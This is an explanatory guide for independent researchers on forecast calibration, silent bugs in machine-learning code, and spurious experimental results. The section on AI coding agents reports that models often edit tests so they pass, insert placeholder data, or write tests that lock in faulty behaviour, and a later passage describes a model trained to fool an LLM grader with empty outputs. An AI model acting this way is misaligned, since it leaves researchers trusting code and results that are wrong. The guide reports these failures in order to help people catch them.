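People also misjudge how much time AI saves them. In 2025 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI. Bowley (2026) recounts in *METR's developer productivity research* that the developers thought AI was speeding them up. The slowdown result is now out of date. METR (2026) later estimated that tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for developers from the original study and 4 percent less for new recruits. Both uncertainty ranges included no effect, and METR thinks the true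 speedup could be much higher, because developers held back the tasks they expected AI to help with most. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many developers now also run several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to measure. METR still considers developers' own estimates of their speedup quite unreliable.

People make the same misjudgment on small tasks. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that people expected AI to save 55.7 seconds on tasks such as simple arithmetic and summaries, but it saved 7.5 seconds. They accurately predicted how long they would take without AI. Using AI first made their beliefs about the time saved less accurate, so practice with it does not correct the misjudgment.

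Feedback on how people use AI looks more promising. In an experiment by Maier and colleagues, 704 people practised fractions with or without an AI assistant. Between exercises, the researchers showed some of those with the assistant how much help they had requested and what this meant for their skills. The odds that these learners asked for a complete answer fell by about half, and their results on a later test without AI improved. Awarding points for working independently had no detectable effect. A solo learner could do something similar by recording which parts of a project she wrote herself, then rebuilding one of them each month without the assistant.

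### Scoring one's own forecasts

Before rebuilding that part, she can write down how likely she thinks she is to succeed. Comparing many such forecasts with the results measures her calibration, which is how closely her confidence matches how often she is right. If she is well calibrated, about 70 percent of the things she gives a 70 percent chance will happen.

The Brier score puts a number on each forecast:

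Brier score = (f − o)²

Here *f* is the probability she wrote down, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. She averages the scores, and lower is better. Always saying 50 percent gives a score of 0.25. She can't improve her expected score by exaggerating or hedging, because if the true probability is *p*, her expected score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)², which is lowest when she writes down *p*.

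An independent researcher who published their first AI security paper in 2026 reported estimating the chance of acceptance for that paper and an earlier economics paper. The researcher gave the economics paper a 65 percent chance, but the journal rejected it, and gave the security paper a 30 percent chance, but a workshop accepted it.

economics paper: (0.65 − 0)² = 0.42

security paper: (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49

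Both scores are much worse than 0.25. The first forecast was too confident and the second was not confident enough. Two cases are weak evidence, though, because even a perfectly calibrated person would get both of these forecasts wrong about one time in ten (0.35 × 0.30 = 0.105).

Suppose a learner gives certain events a 70 percent chance, but they happen only half the time. She needs about 45 such forecasts to have a four in five chance of detecting the problem with an ordinary statistical test. If the events happen 60 percent of the time, she needs about 170. Nobody submits that many papers, so most of the forecasts in her log have to be about smaller things, such as whether a probe will score above 80 percent on new statements or whether a script will need more than a day of debugging. At three forecasts a week, she would have about 40 after three months. She should score different kinds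 of forecast separately, since someone who predicts her experiments well may still be poor at predicting what reviewers will say or whether a program will admit her.

A learner who forecasts whether her papers will be accepted also needs a fair baseline for her Brier score. If a workshop accepts a quarter of its submissions, anyone who always says 25 percent will average about 0.19 without reading the papers. She would have to beat that score, not just the 0.25 she would get by always saying 50 percent, to show that she knows something about her own work. Even then, a good Brier score doesn't measure research ability. A learner who has nine out of ten papers rejected will average 0.09 if she gives each one a 10 percent chance.

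## How can one person find bugs that raise no error?

A mistake in the code can make a forecast about an experiment come true. The engineer with the truth probe might predict a score above 80 percent, get 94, and count the forecast as a success, although her script had accidentally given the probe the answers. This would be a silent bug, a mistake in a program that triggers no error message and produces plausible but wrong output.

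Machine learning code is prone to silent bugs partly because a neural network can learn to reduce its loss even when other parts of the program are wrong. Karpathy (2019), in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, gives the example of a programmer who adds mirrored copies of some images to the training data but forgets to mirror the labels. The network can learn to recognize mirrored images and reverse its answers for them, so it still works fairly well.

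The other difficulty is that nobody knows the right final number in advance. A programmer who writes a sorting function knows what a sorted list looks like, but the engineer runs her experiment because she doesn't know how well a probe will do on a new model. If a bug lowers the probe's score from 94 to 88 percent, the result will still look plausible to her.

### Where silent bugs come from

Some silent bugs are in widely used libraries. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) examines 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras, the main programming interface to the machine learning library TensorFlow. It identifies 77 silent bugs that developers had reproduced and fixed, and sorts them into seven categories by effect and four levels by severity. Wrong calculations were the largest category, at 30 percent. In one report, a model scored 100 percent after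 training but 50 percent after the user saved and reloaded it.

The researchers also surveyed 103 users, and 72.8 percent of them considered silent bugs more problematic than ordinary ones. The researchers had emailed over 4,000 people, so those who replied may have had worse experiences than most. The 77 bugs are old, but silent bugs are still being found. In *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found 31 in PyTorch, another widely used library, and 74 percent of them had been there for more than three years.

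A learner should suspect her own code first. In *Training with Confidence*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 88 silent training errors with known causes and traced 32 percent to the user's code and 32 percent to the main library. The rest came from mathematical routines, hardware, compilers and other sources. The true share of user errors is probably higher, because 70 of the 88 came from the issue pages of software projects, where people mostly report faults in the software rather than in their own code.

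Watching the loss often doesn't reveal these bugs. During training of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model, a bug made copies of the same parameters on different processors diverge. The loss and accuracy looked normal, and the team took 10 days to notice.

Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck, a program that looks for such errors by checking the steps of training rather than the loss. It first records what happens inside working training scripts, including which functions they call, in what order, and how the parameters change, and infers rules from these records. For example, a rule might require each call to the optimizer, the code that adjusts the parameters, to actually change them. TrainCheck then checks a new script against these rules continuously as it runs.

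TrainCheck caught 18 of the 20 real errors that the team reproduced, each within one training step of the mistake taking effect. Monitors that watched only loss, accuracy and similar signals caught 2. When TrainCheck had learned its rules from five or six working scripts of the same kind, fewer than 2 percent of the rules raised false alarms on other working scripts. But its rules concern how a training script should behave, so they can't detect that the engineer scored her probe on a different set of statements from the one she intended.

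### Checks with known answers

A sanity check is a quick test whose correct answer the programmer knows in advance. She can't know her model's final score beforehand, but she can work out what should happen in simpler situations. Many of the usual checks come from Karpathy's recipe. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) measured how well several of them work by planting 17 kinds of silent bug in working PyTorch models.

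The quickest check is to compare the loss before training with theory. An untrained model that chooses among C options should give each a probability of about 1/C, so its loss should be

−ln(1/C) = ln C

For a true-or-false probe, the expected starting loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. A starting loss of 3 suggests that the loss formula is wrong or the initial parameters are too large. But Gwardys found standard image models whose default settings made them start at two to six times ln C, where C is the number of classes, so a high starting loss doesn't prove there is a bug. The check also misses mistakes that only matter once the model has learned something.

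Next, the engineer can train on one batch, a group of examples that the model processes together, with as few as two examples. The model should memorize them, and its loss should fall almost to zero. If it doesn't, something is broken between the labels, the loss and the parameters. This check caught 24 percent of the bugs Gwardys planted in 103 models. It caught 89 percent of those that set the size of the parameter updates to zero, but none of those that leaked information from one example to another, since a leak doesn't stop a model from memorizing. On 191 other models that weren't used to tune the tool, it caught 22 percent of the bugs, while Gwardys's full set of 18 checks caught 78 percent.

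Shuffling the labels tests whether a good score depends on the right answers. The engineer marks her statements "true" or "false" at random, trains the probe and scores it on test data. It should get about 50 percent, and with 200 test statements it will usually land between 43 and 57. If it still gets 94, the labels must be reaching the probe some other way, perhaps because her script saved them among the inputs. She has to shuffle before the script builds its inputs, or the saved labels won't match the shuffled ones and the check will miss the leak. The check also can't reveal a bug that only weakens the probe, because even a working probe gets about 50 percent on shuffled labels.

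Feeding the model blank inputs shows whether it uses the data at all. Karpathy suggests setting every input to zero and training again, which should give a worse result. If the engineer's probe still gets 94 percent, perhaps 94 percent of her test statements are true and the probe has learned to answer "true" every time. This test won't show that part of the data is missing, because the rest can still improve the score. When Gwardys blocked half of each model's input features, the tool caught 96 percent of the cases by testing the features separately.

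A gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as a parameter changes, and the optimizer uses it to decide how to adjust that parameter. A programmer can check it by moving one parameter *w* slightly up and down by *h*:

gradient ≈ (L(w + h) − L(w − h)) / 2h

One person can check gradient code by comparing its output with a numerical estimate, (L(w + h) − L(w − h)) / 2h, where L is the loss, w is a weight and h is a small number. If L is w² and w is 3, the gradient should be 6. With h = 0.01, the formula gives (9.0601 − 8.9401) / 0.02 = 6. This check matters mostly for people who write their own gradient code, because libraries normally calculate gradients automatically. A program that correctly calculates the gradient of the wrong loss will still pass the check.

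Small cases solved by hand are more widely useful. One of the Keras bugs showed up in a dataset of three examples, split into a batch of two with an average loss of 10 and a batch of one with a loss of 9. Keras averaged 10 and 9 and reported 9.5, but working it out by hand gives (2 × 10 + 1 × 9) / 3 = 9.67. The engineer can test her data loading and scoring the same way, though only for the mistakes she thinks of.

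She can also compare her program with a trusted version of the same model. If she copies the same parameters into both and gives them the same input, the first layer where the outputs differ probably contains the bug. But the trusted version may be wrong. Gwardys's tool found a bug in GCViT, an image model in the popular library timm, that made the prediction for one image depend on the other images in the batch. Comparing the same library's outputs on two kinds of processor is an even weaker check, and would have missed 96 percent of the silent bugs that Zhang and colleagues found in PyTorch.

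Finally, she should change one thing at a time. Karpathy adds each new component separately and checks that it improves performance as expected. He also writes a slow version of a calculation with explicit loops, then replaces one loop at a time with a faster operation and checks that the result stays the same. This makes a new bug easier to locate, but it won't reveal one that was in the code from the beginning.

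Most of these checks concern the model, but many silent bugs are outside it. Gwardys examined 28 PyTorch problems posted on Stack Overflow. Nine were silent bugs, and only three of those were of a kind the tool could detect. The other six included a script that shuffled the inputs and labels independently, so they no longer matched, and one that never reset its running total of the loss. The tool could in principle detect three of 18 published errors from the TrainCheck study.

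### A missing mask

Suppose the engineer builds a small language model with a vocabulary of 50,257 words and pieces of words, and trains it on sentences such as "The cat sat on the mat". The model predicts every next word at once, so it predicts "cat" from "The" at the same time as "sat" from "The cat". Since the whole sentence enters the network together, a causal mask has to block each position from using the words that come after it. She forgets the mask, so when the model predicts "sat", it can copy "sat" from its input.

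The starting loss should be ln(50,257), or 10.82, and hers is about 10.8. The untrained model hasn't learned to use any of its input, so the missing mask makes no difference yet. After some training, the loss falls to 0.1. The loss is −ln p, as for the probe, so a loss of 0.1 means that the right word typically got a probability p of

e^(−0.1) = 0.90

Small models trained on web text usually end up with a loss of around 3, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.05 for the correct next word. Someone who doesn't know this might be delighted with a loss of 0.1, even though ordinary text isn't that predictable. Testing on new text won't reveal the bug, because the model can copy the next word there too. The problem only becomes obvious when she uses the model to write something, because it then has no next word to copy and produces nonsense.

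| Check | With the mask | Without the mask | Exposes the bug? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting loss | About 10.8 | About 10.8 | No |
| Memorizing one small batch | Loss falls almost to 0 | Loss falls almost to 0 | No |
| Blank inputs | Much worse than real text | Much worse than real text | No |
| Numerical gradients | Match | Match | No |
| Training on random words | Loss stays at 4.6 or above | Loss falls well below 4.6 | Yes |
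| Averaging 1, 3, 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 3, 3 | Yes |
| Trusted version with the same parameters | Same outputs | Different outputs | Yes |
| Changing a later word | Earlier predictions stay the same | Earlier predictions change | Yes |

For the random-word check, she generates fresh text by drawing words at random from a list of 100. Earlier words then don't help predict the next one, so a properly masked model can't average a loss below ln(100), or about 4.6. Label shuffling would miss this bug, because shuffling the words to be predicted separately from the text would remove the right answer from the input, and copying would stop working.

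The averaging check tests attention, the part of the network that combines information from different positions. If each position gives equal weight to itself and the positions before it, the inputs 1, 3 and 5 should produce the running averages 1, 2 and 3. Without the mask that hides later positions, every position averages all three numbers and gets 3.

The most direct check is to change a later word and see whether any earlier prediction changes, which works even before training. In Karpathy's version, the gradient of each prediction with respect to every later input should be zero. She has to look for very small differences, because an untrained network gives almost the same weight to everything. When Gwardys planted a leak between examples in one untrained model, its outputs changed by only 2.5 millionths, which the tool at first did not flag. None of the tool's 18 checks covers leaks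 between words in the same passage, so she would need to write this one herself, in about ten lines of code.

### An analysis that would have used empty columns

Silent bugs also affect people who don't train models. MATS (2026) analyzed five rounds of applications to its fellowship to help design the next selection process. The code used pandas, a Python library for handling tables, and a bug involving pandas' data type for text would have silently emptied several columns. One recorded whether any research group had ranked the applicant, which was the study's main outcome. Others related to scores on a coding test.

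The analysts caught the bug in checks they ran before the analysis, and 16 automatic tests now check for similar problems. None of the checks on neural networks would have caught it. A learner can write such tests for her own data in a few minutes. They could check that the table has the expected number of rows, that no important column is empty, and that a yes-or-no column contains both answers. She should run them every time she loads the data, because a library update can change how the library stores a column.

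### When an AI agent writes the code

An AI agent can write an experiment and its tests before the learner has read either. Barnes (2026), an astronomer, notes in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* that an agent can produce thousands of lines of working code in minutes, while a researcher may need days or weeks to check them. A learner who asks an agent for a language model instead of building one by hand may not have thought about how it makes predictions, and so may not know that it needs a mask to hide the tokens it is learning to predict.

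An agent can also change code that the researcher has already checked. Barnes describes a project in which step 8 uses data from step 2. If an agent later edits the step 2 script without telling the researcher, she won't know that the step 8 result is out of date. *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science* (2025) warns that AI models often modify tests to make them pass, and that agents may insert placeholder data to satisfy a test instead of doing the real work. A learner should therefore look at every change to a test file, even if she only skims the other changes.

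When an agent writes tests for its own code, the tests may repeat its mistake. Suppose an agent leaves out the mask, runs its function on 1, 3 and 5, and records 3, 3, 3 as the expected answer. The test passes, and it will fail if anybody adds the mask. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) describes a real case in which a language model wrote a test that required the wrong answer after seeing a faulty function for comparing text. The model wrote a correct test when it saw the correct function.

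In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) planted faults in 145 past changes to three scientific Python projects and had a language model write tests for the changed code. Depending on the project, 8 to 17 percent of the tests required the faulty behavior, while only 2.4 to 4.8 percent exposed the fault. After several later changes to the projects, 83 to 91 percent of the tests that required the faulty behavior still passed only on the faulty code. The model could revise each test until it passed, and nobody read the results. A beginner in a hurry may work the same way, though a careful programmer would do better.

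AI-written tests aren't generally worse than human ones. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), tests by Claude caught 75 percent of planted bugs, compared with 65 percent for Cursor, 55 percent for Codex and 57 percent for human-written tests. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compared over 200,000 files and found that agents covered unusual inputs, such as zeros and missing values, more often than people did, but their tests gave less consistent results from run to run. These findings are compatible with those of Charoosaei and colleagues. A score on planted bugs measures how well tests detect changes to code that the researchers assume is correct, so a test that has recorded a wrong answer can still score well.

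The expected answers therefore need to come from outside the code. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) had a language model work them out from the task description, without showing it the faulty program. A learner can work them out herself and include them in her request before the agent writes anything, for example by stating that 1, 3, 5 must become 1, 2, 3.

When a test fails, a researcher working alone should find out why before she lets the agent change the test to make it pass. The system in *Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration for Unit Test Generation via Human-Testing-Inspired Workflows* (2026) retained failing tests that appeared to reveal a fault. Two of the researchers reviewed 167 of these tests and confirmed that 154 had found real bugs.

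She can also test the tests. Barnes recommends breaking the code on purpose, for example by changing a "less than" sign to "greater than", and checking that at least one test fails. He considers this especially important when one agent has written both the code and the tests. The engineer would delete the mask and rerun the tests. If they all still pass, they can't detect that bug. Some changes don't affect a program's behavior, though, so she should choose one that ought to.

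### A second reader

The share of bugs that human code review finds is hard to measure because nobody can count the bugs that stay hidden. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 8,639 discussion threads from human reviews of popular open-source projects, after removing trivial comments. Only 865, about 10 percent, concerned actual bugs. The rest included style and naming remarks and unfounded concerns. The researchers separately collected 689 bugs that were found only after a change had been merged. The two samples can't be combined into a detection rate, but they show that careful projects regularly let bugs through.

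Code reviews appear to help. Yang and colleagues cite research that found fewer defects after release in projects where more people took part in reviews, and a smaller proportion of useful comments on larger changes. A learner who can get half an hour of a friend's time should probably show them the 50 lines that load the data and compute the score, rather than the whole project.

AI reviewers are now good enough to be worth using on everything. Yang and colleagues tested them on 1,000 changes that each contained a known bug. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before accepting the change, and people found the other half only later. The best AI reviewer named the bug in its first five comments 71.9 percent of the time. Five months earlier, the best result was 47.7 percent. The AI reviewer found 79.6 percent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2 percent of those they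 had missed. These figures don't count false alarms, and results were much worse on a company's private code, where recognizing a bug more often required knowledge of the project. A learner's experiment may present the same difficulty, since she may never have written down what it is supposed to do.

Results also depend heavily on the test. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) scored five AI models on a measure that combines how many problems a reviewer finds with how many of its reports are right. The models scored 0.847 out of 1 on artificial bugs but 0.066 on real proposed changes.

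*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude models, each at three levels of effort, on 55 wrong and 35 correct changes to Django, a Python web framework. The changes were difficult to judge because all of them had already passed one set of tests. The strongest model, Opus 5.5, accepted 67 percent of the wrong changes at low effort and 45 percent at high effort. No other combination of model and effort accepted a smaller share. Two of the three researchers work at a company whose product uses AI review. The researchers also report that 32 of the 55 wrong changes lacked behavior that the original request may not have required, so some of these acceptances may have been reasonable.

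Across all nine combinations, the reviewers accepted wrong changes in 290 of 495 reviews and rejected correct ones in 27 of 315. If half of the changes a learner submits are wrong, then

chance of a bug after approval = 0.586 / (0.586 + 0.914) = 39 percent

chance of a bug after rejection = 0.414 / (0.414 + 0.086) = 83 percent

She should look closely at a rejection but take little reassurance from an approval. Reviews in this experiment cost about 9 cents each with Opus 5.5, so she can afford to request one after every substantial change.

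She will probably learn more from an AI reviewer if her question requires it to run the code. Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers spent most of their time reading and searching, and that the best one executed code in only 9.7 percent of its turns. Instructions that encouraged more exploration improved detection by up to 5.8 percent and cost 10 percent more. She could ask the reviewer to change the last word of a passage and report whether any earlier prediction changes, then verify the answer herself. Asking only whether the code is correct invites a quick reading. She should use a new session and leave out the first agent's description of the code, because some reviewers in the study missed bugs after trusting misleading descriptions and comments.

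## How can a correct program still give a false result?

The engineer's program may do exactly what she intended and still produce a spurious result, which is a finding that looks real but comes from chance, leaked data, a weak comparison or selective reporting. Testing the code won't catch this, because the mistake is in the experiment's design or in how she interprets the result.

### Test data that leaks into training

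Leakage happens when information about the test data reaches the model during training, so the test score no longer shows how the model handles new cases. It can happen even if no statement is in both sets. Suppose most of the engineer's facts appear in two wordings, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is located in France", and she splits the statements at random. A probe with 4,096 weights can normally fit 1,000 training statements perfectly, whatever their labels, so it can memorize facts and recognize the reworded copies. If a share *q* of the test statements have a near-copy in the training data, and the probe gets all of those right, then

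score = q + (1 − q) × accuracy on new facts

If *q* = 0.8 and the probe is 70 percent accurate on new facts, its score is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94, so she would report 94 percent accuracy instead of 70. She can prevent this by putting all the statements about any one city in the same set.

Professional scientists often make such mistakes. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected reviews that had found leakage and counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. Princeton University's running list of such reviews, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. These totals can't show how common leakage is, because the list only includes reviews that found errors. The rate varies widely from one review to another. The survey's preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility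 Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022), lists problems in 53 of 100 neuropsychiatry papers but only 11 of 58 software engineering papers.

Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined research on predicting civil wars, where several papers had reported that complex models far outperformed logistic regression, the decades-old method that the engineer uses for her probe. Every such claim failed to reproduce because of leakage. After the errors were fixed, the complex models were not meaningfully better than logistic regression. They also did no better than a rule that predicts war wherever there was one the year before, according to the blog post *What is a claim in ML-oriented research* (2021). The errors showed up only in the code and data, so nobody could have found them by reading the papers. Leading journals can miss leakage too. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist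 for ML-based science* mentions a cancer paper in *Nature* that collected over 600 citations before anyone noticed the leakage.

### Chance and repeated tries

Researchers often call a result significant at the 5 percent level if chance alone would produce one at least that strong no more than 5 percent of the time. Suppose the engineer tests for 20 unrelated properties in a model that represents none of them. The chance of at least one false positive is

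1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

If she requires each result to pass a stricter level of 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025, the chance falls to about 5 percent. But this correction requires her to know how many comparisons she made. She may have tried several layers, prompts and ways of averaging the activations, and forgotten the ones that gave no result. Statisticians call such choices researcher degrees of freedom. Princeton University's *REFORMS*, a checklist by 19 researchers, warns that each of these choices can change a study's conclusions. Even an honest researcher can get a false result this way if, as in a replication, she stops adjusting once the result looks right.

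Choosing the best score has the same effect. Suppose she trains a probe on each of a model's 32 layers, none of which contains any relevant information, and scores them on 200 test statements. Each score will vary around 50 percent with a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 3.5 percentage points

If the scores were independent, the best of the 32 would average about 57 percent. Neighboring layers give similar scores, so the actual average is lower. This can't explain a result of 94 percent, but it could easily explain why layer 14 beat layer 13 by two points.

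Even one unchanged model gives different scores on different runs. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models on three math tests with 20 random seeds each. On the small tests, scores varied by 5 to 15 percentage points. One of them, AIME 2024, has only 30 questions, so a single answer is worth 3.3 points. A small DeepSeek model averaged 28.7 percent on it, with a standard deviation of 4.8. The difference between two single runs of that model has a standard deviation of

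4.8 × √2 = 6.8 points

so the second run will beat the first by 7 points or more about 15 percent of the time, although nothing has changed. If she averages ten runs on each side, the standard deviation falls to 6.8 / √10, or about 2.1 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds on small tests.

More seeds don't add more problems, though, so ten runs give a good estimate of how the model does on those 30 problems but a poor one of how it does on others. These seeds also changed only how a finished model wrote its answers. To compare training methods, the engineer would have to repeat the training too, which takes seconds with a probe but may be too expensive with a language model. If she can afford only three training runs, she should report all three.

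### Weak baselines, bad metrics and chosen examples

A probe with 90 percent accuracy shows nothing if 90 percent of the engineer's statements are true. Balanced accuracy exposes a probe that always answers "true" by averaging its scores on true and false statements:

(100 + 0) / 2 = 50 percent

A more demanding baseline uses the same statements but leaves out whatever she wants to credit for the result, in this case the language model. She could train a logistic regression on a list of the words in each statement. If it scores 90 percent, her probe's 94 percent is weak evidence that the language model represents truth.

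A researcher can choose a suitable baseline and still run it badly, for example by spending three weeks tuning a new method and then running the old one once with its default settings. Hochlehnert and colleagues moved scores by up to 15 points just by changing the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. They advise choosing the best settings separately for each model.

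The metric may also reward the wrong thing. A program that grades math answers may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". In their review of 58 studies of such graders, Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, cite an audit of four grader configurations. They accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of answers that were mathematically identical to the key. Suppose a model solves 70 percent of problems but the grader rejects a fifth of its correct answers, so it scores 56. If training only teaches the model to write answers in the expected format, and the grader now rejects 2 percent of the correct ones, the score becomes

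0.70 × 0.98 = 68.6 percent

The researcher would report a gain of almost 13 points for a model that is no better at math.

Language models that grade answers often make the opposite mistake and accept bad ones. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that trained a model to satisfy such a grader. By the end, 94 percent of the model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:", and the grader approved them. Reading ten outputs would have been enough to discover this.

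Reading only the best outputs also misleads. If one output in ten is impressive by luck, a researcher who generates 100 will have about ten impressive examples to show. She should show a random sample, or at least state how many outputs she looked through.

### Interpretable features in random networks

Interpretability researchers have had to revise their reading of a popular metric because of a simple control. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a very large dictionary:

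x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Here *x* is the list of activations, each *d* is a fixed direction, and each *z* is how strongly the corresponding item, called a latent, is present. For any text, nearly all the *z* values are zero. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to a concept the model has learned, such as legal terminology.

The autoencoder has tens of thousands of latents, so researchers have language models interpret them. One language model reads the texts that activate a latent and writes a description, and then a language model uses the description to predict which other texts will activate that latent. Many researchers took accurate predictions as evidence that the autoencoder had found real features of the model being studied.

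Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the procedure on networks that had learned nothing. They replaced the parameters of the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with random numbers of similar size. In many settings, especially for the larger models, the interpretability scores were close to those for the trained models. In a further control, they gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared, and the scores fell to about chance.

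The second control helps explain the first. A random network still turns the same word into similar numbers each time, so an autoencoder can find latents that detect single words. One latent from an untrained network responded to "trainers" in texts about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. It is easy to describe, but it reflects nothing the network learned. Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how many different words activated each latent. The number rose in later layers of the trained models but not of the random ones.

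*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) used trained language models but kept parts of the autoencoder random or nearly random. In the main comparison, these restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on identifying a concept from a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts in the model.

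The closest matches mostly came from a version that isn't very random, because its directions could move during training as long as their cosine similarity to the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. A direction at that limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 to the direction training pushes it toward, so it can learn a good deal. When the directions couldn't move at all, editing scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and a measure of how well the autoencoder reproduces the activations fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Completely random directions matched trained ones at identifying concepts in at least one setting, where both scored 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this partly to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance.

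These results mean that a high average score on these metrics is not enough to show that a sparse autoencoder has found what a model learned. A learner who trains one should also report the score for a random network on the same metrics. Neither team concludes that sparse autoencoders are useless, and Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim that trained models yield nothing beyond what random ones do.

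### Random rewards and better math scores

A surprising reinforcement learning result, measured against an uncertain baseline, started a dispute. In this training, a language model writes several answers to a problem, a program rewards the correct ones, and the training algorithm makes rewarded answers more likely. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues gave out rewards at random instead. The math model Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved by 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, compared with 28.8 points for correct rewards. Random rewards often failed to improve other families of models.

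Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven papers with similar claims and argued that most had understated how good the models were before training. *Spurious Rewards* started from a score of about 49 percent, but Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3 percent for the same model. With that baseline, the gain is about 6 points instead of 21. Training may therefore have taught the model mainly to cope with an awkward prompt or answer format.

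This comparison has its own weakness, because it takes the score before training from one setup and the score after training from another. A better setup might have raised both scores. Chandak and colleagues relied on published numbers, so they showed that the evidence for the gains was poor but could not rule the gains out. Settling the question requires running the models from before and after training in the same setup. Hochlehnert and colleagues did this for several models trained with ordinary rewards. The table gives some of their results as average percentages with standard deviations.

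| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-Distill 1.5B, before further training | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS2, trained from it | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 | 84.1 ± 0.2 |
| DeepScaleR, trained from it | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before further training | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 8.7 ± 3.9 | 64.3 ± 0.5 |
| Oat-Zero, trained from it | 28.0 ± 3.1 | 8.8 ± 2.5 | 79.4 ± 0.3 |

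The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 percent on several tests, but the re-run found no significant improvement. The re-run did confirm DeepScaleR's gains. Oat-Zero gained 15 points on MATH-500 and 7 on AIME 2024, but nothing on the newer AIME 2025.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that test problems had leaked into the training data, and they used a different control. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed the rest word for word 54.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. On a test published after Qwen's release, the rate was zero for both models, so Qwen had almost certainly seen the older problems in training. They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. Correct rewards still improved Qwen on these, but random rewards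 gave no reliable gain. The team concluded that random rewards had only helped the model recall answers it had already seen.

Leakage into Qwen-Math now looks like an incomplete explanation, because it can't account for the similar gains from random rewards that Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found in Llama and QwQ models in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained saved versions of OLMo-2 and found gains on newly generated problems. The training algorithm may also contribute to the gains. When Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used a popular algorithm to train a model on a choice between two equally good options, the model drifted toward whichever it had favored at the start.

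Mao and colleagues' results also show how much the choice of run matters. In one experiment they trained the same version 16 times, starting from 13.5 percent. The best run reached 80 percent, but the average gain was 4.5 points. The 16 runs therefore gained 72 points in total, of which the best run contributed 66.5, so

average gain of the other 15 runs = (72 − 66.5) / 15 ≈ 0.4 points

Someone who trained once would probably have seen almost no effect, while a reader shown only the best run would think random rewards had nearly solved the task. Mao and colleagues, who are interested in what training can achieve, report both figures. But a researcher needs the correct answers to identify the best run, even if the training didn't use them.

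The original 21-point gain is no longer good evidence of how much a model learns from random rewards. Gupta and Joshi still treat the cause of such gains as an open question with several competing explanations.

### Checks for one person

Someone working at home can run most of these controls. The easiest is to look at the material. *Do a sanity check on your experiments* (Reiter, 2025) recommends spending an hour or two reading some of the data, the model's outputs and the evaluation results, looking for anything odd. One of Reiter's PhD students did this before entering a research competition, found that much of the training data made no sense, and decided not to enter. Another student's simple model got 100 percent on a hard task, which Reiter took as a probable sign of leakage. In a third case, two systems had identical scores because of a bug. When Reiter and colleagues tried to reproduce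 experiments from five papers, they found errors of some kind in all five. Reiter expects this check to catch many problems but not all of them.

The engineer could print 30 random statements with their labels and the probe's answers, then read every mistake the probe made on the test data. A score of 94 percent on 200 test statements means there are only 12 mistakes to read.

She should also keep a list of every run, with its date, settings, score and the reason she ran it, including runs she abandoned. She can then write "the best of 32 layers and three prompts", and readers will know she chose from 96 results. A program can add the entries so she doesn't have to decide which runs count.

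Before she starts exploring, she should set aside a final test set, such as all the statements about 50 cities, and use it only once, after she has fixed the analysis. If she changes the probe after seeing the score, she needs a new final set, because the old one has influenced her choices. Even then, a score of 94 percent on 200 statements has a margin of error of about 3 points.

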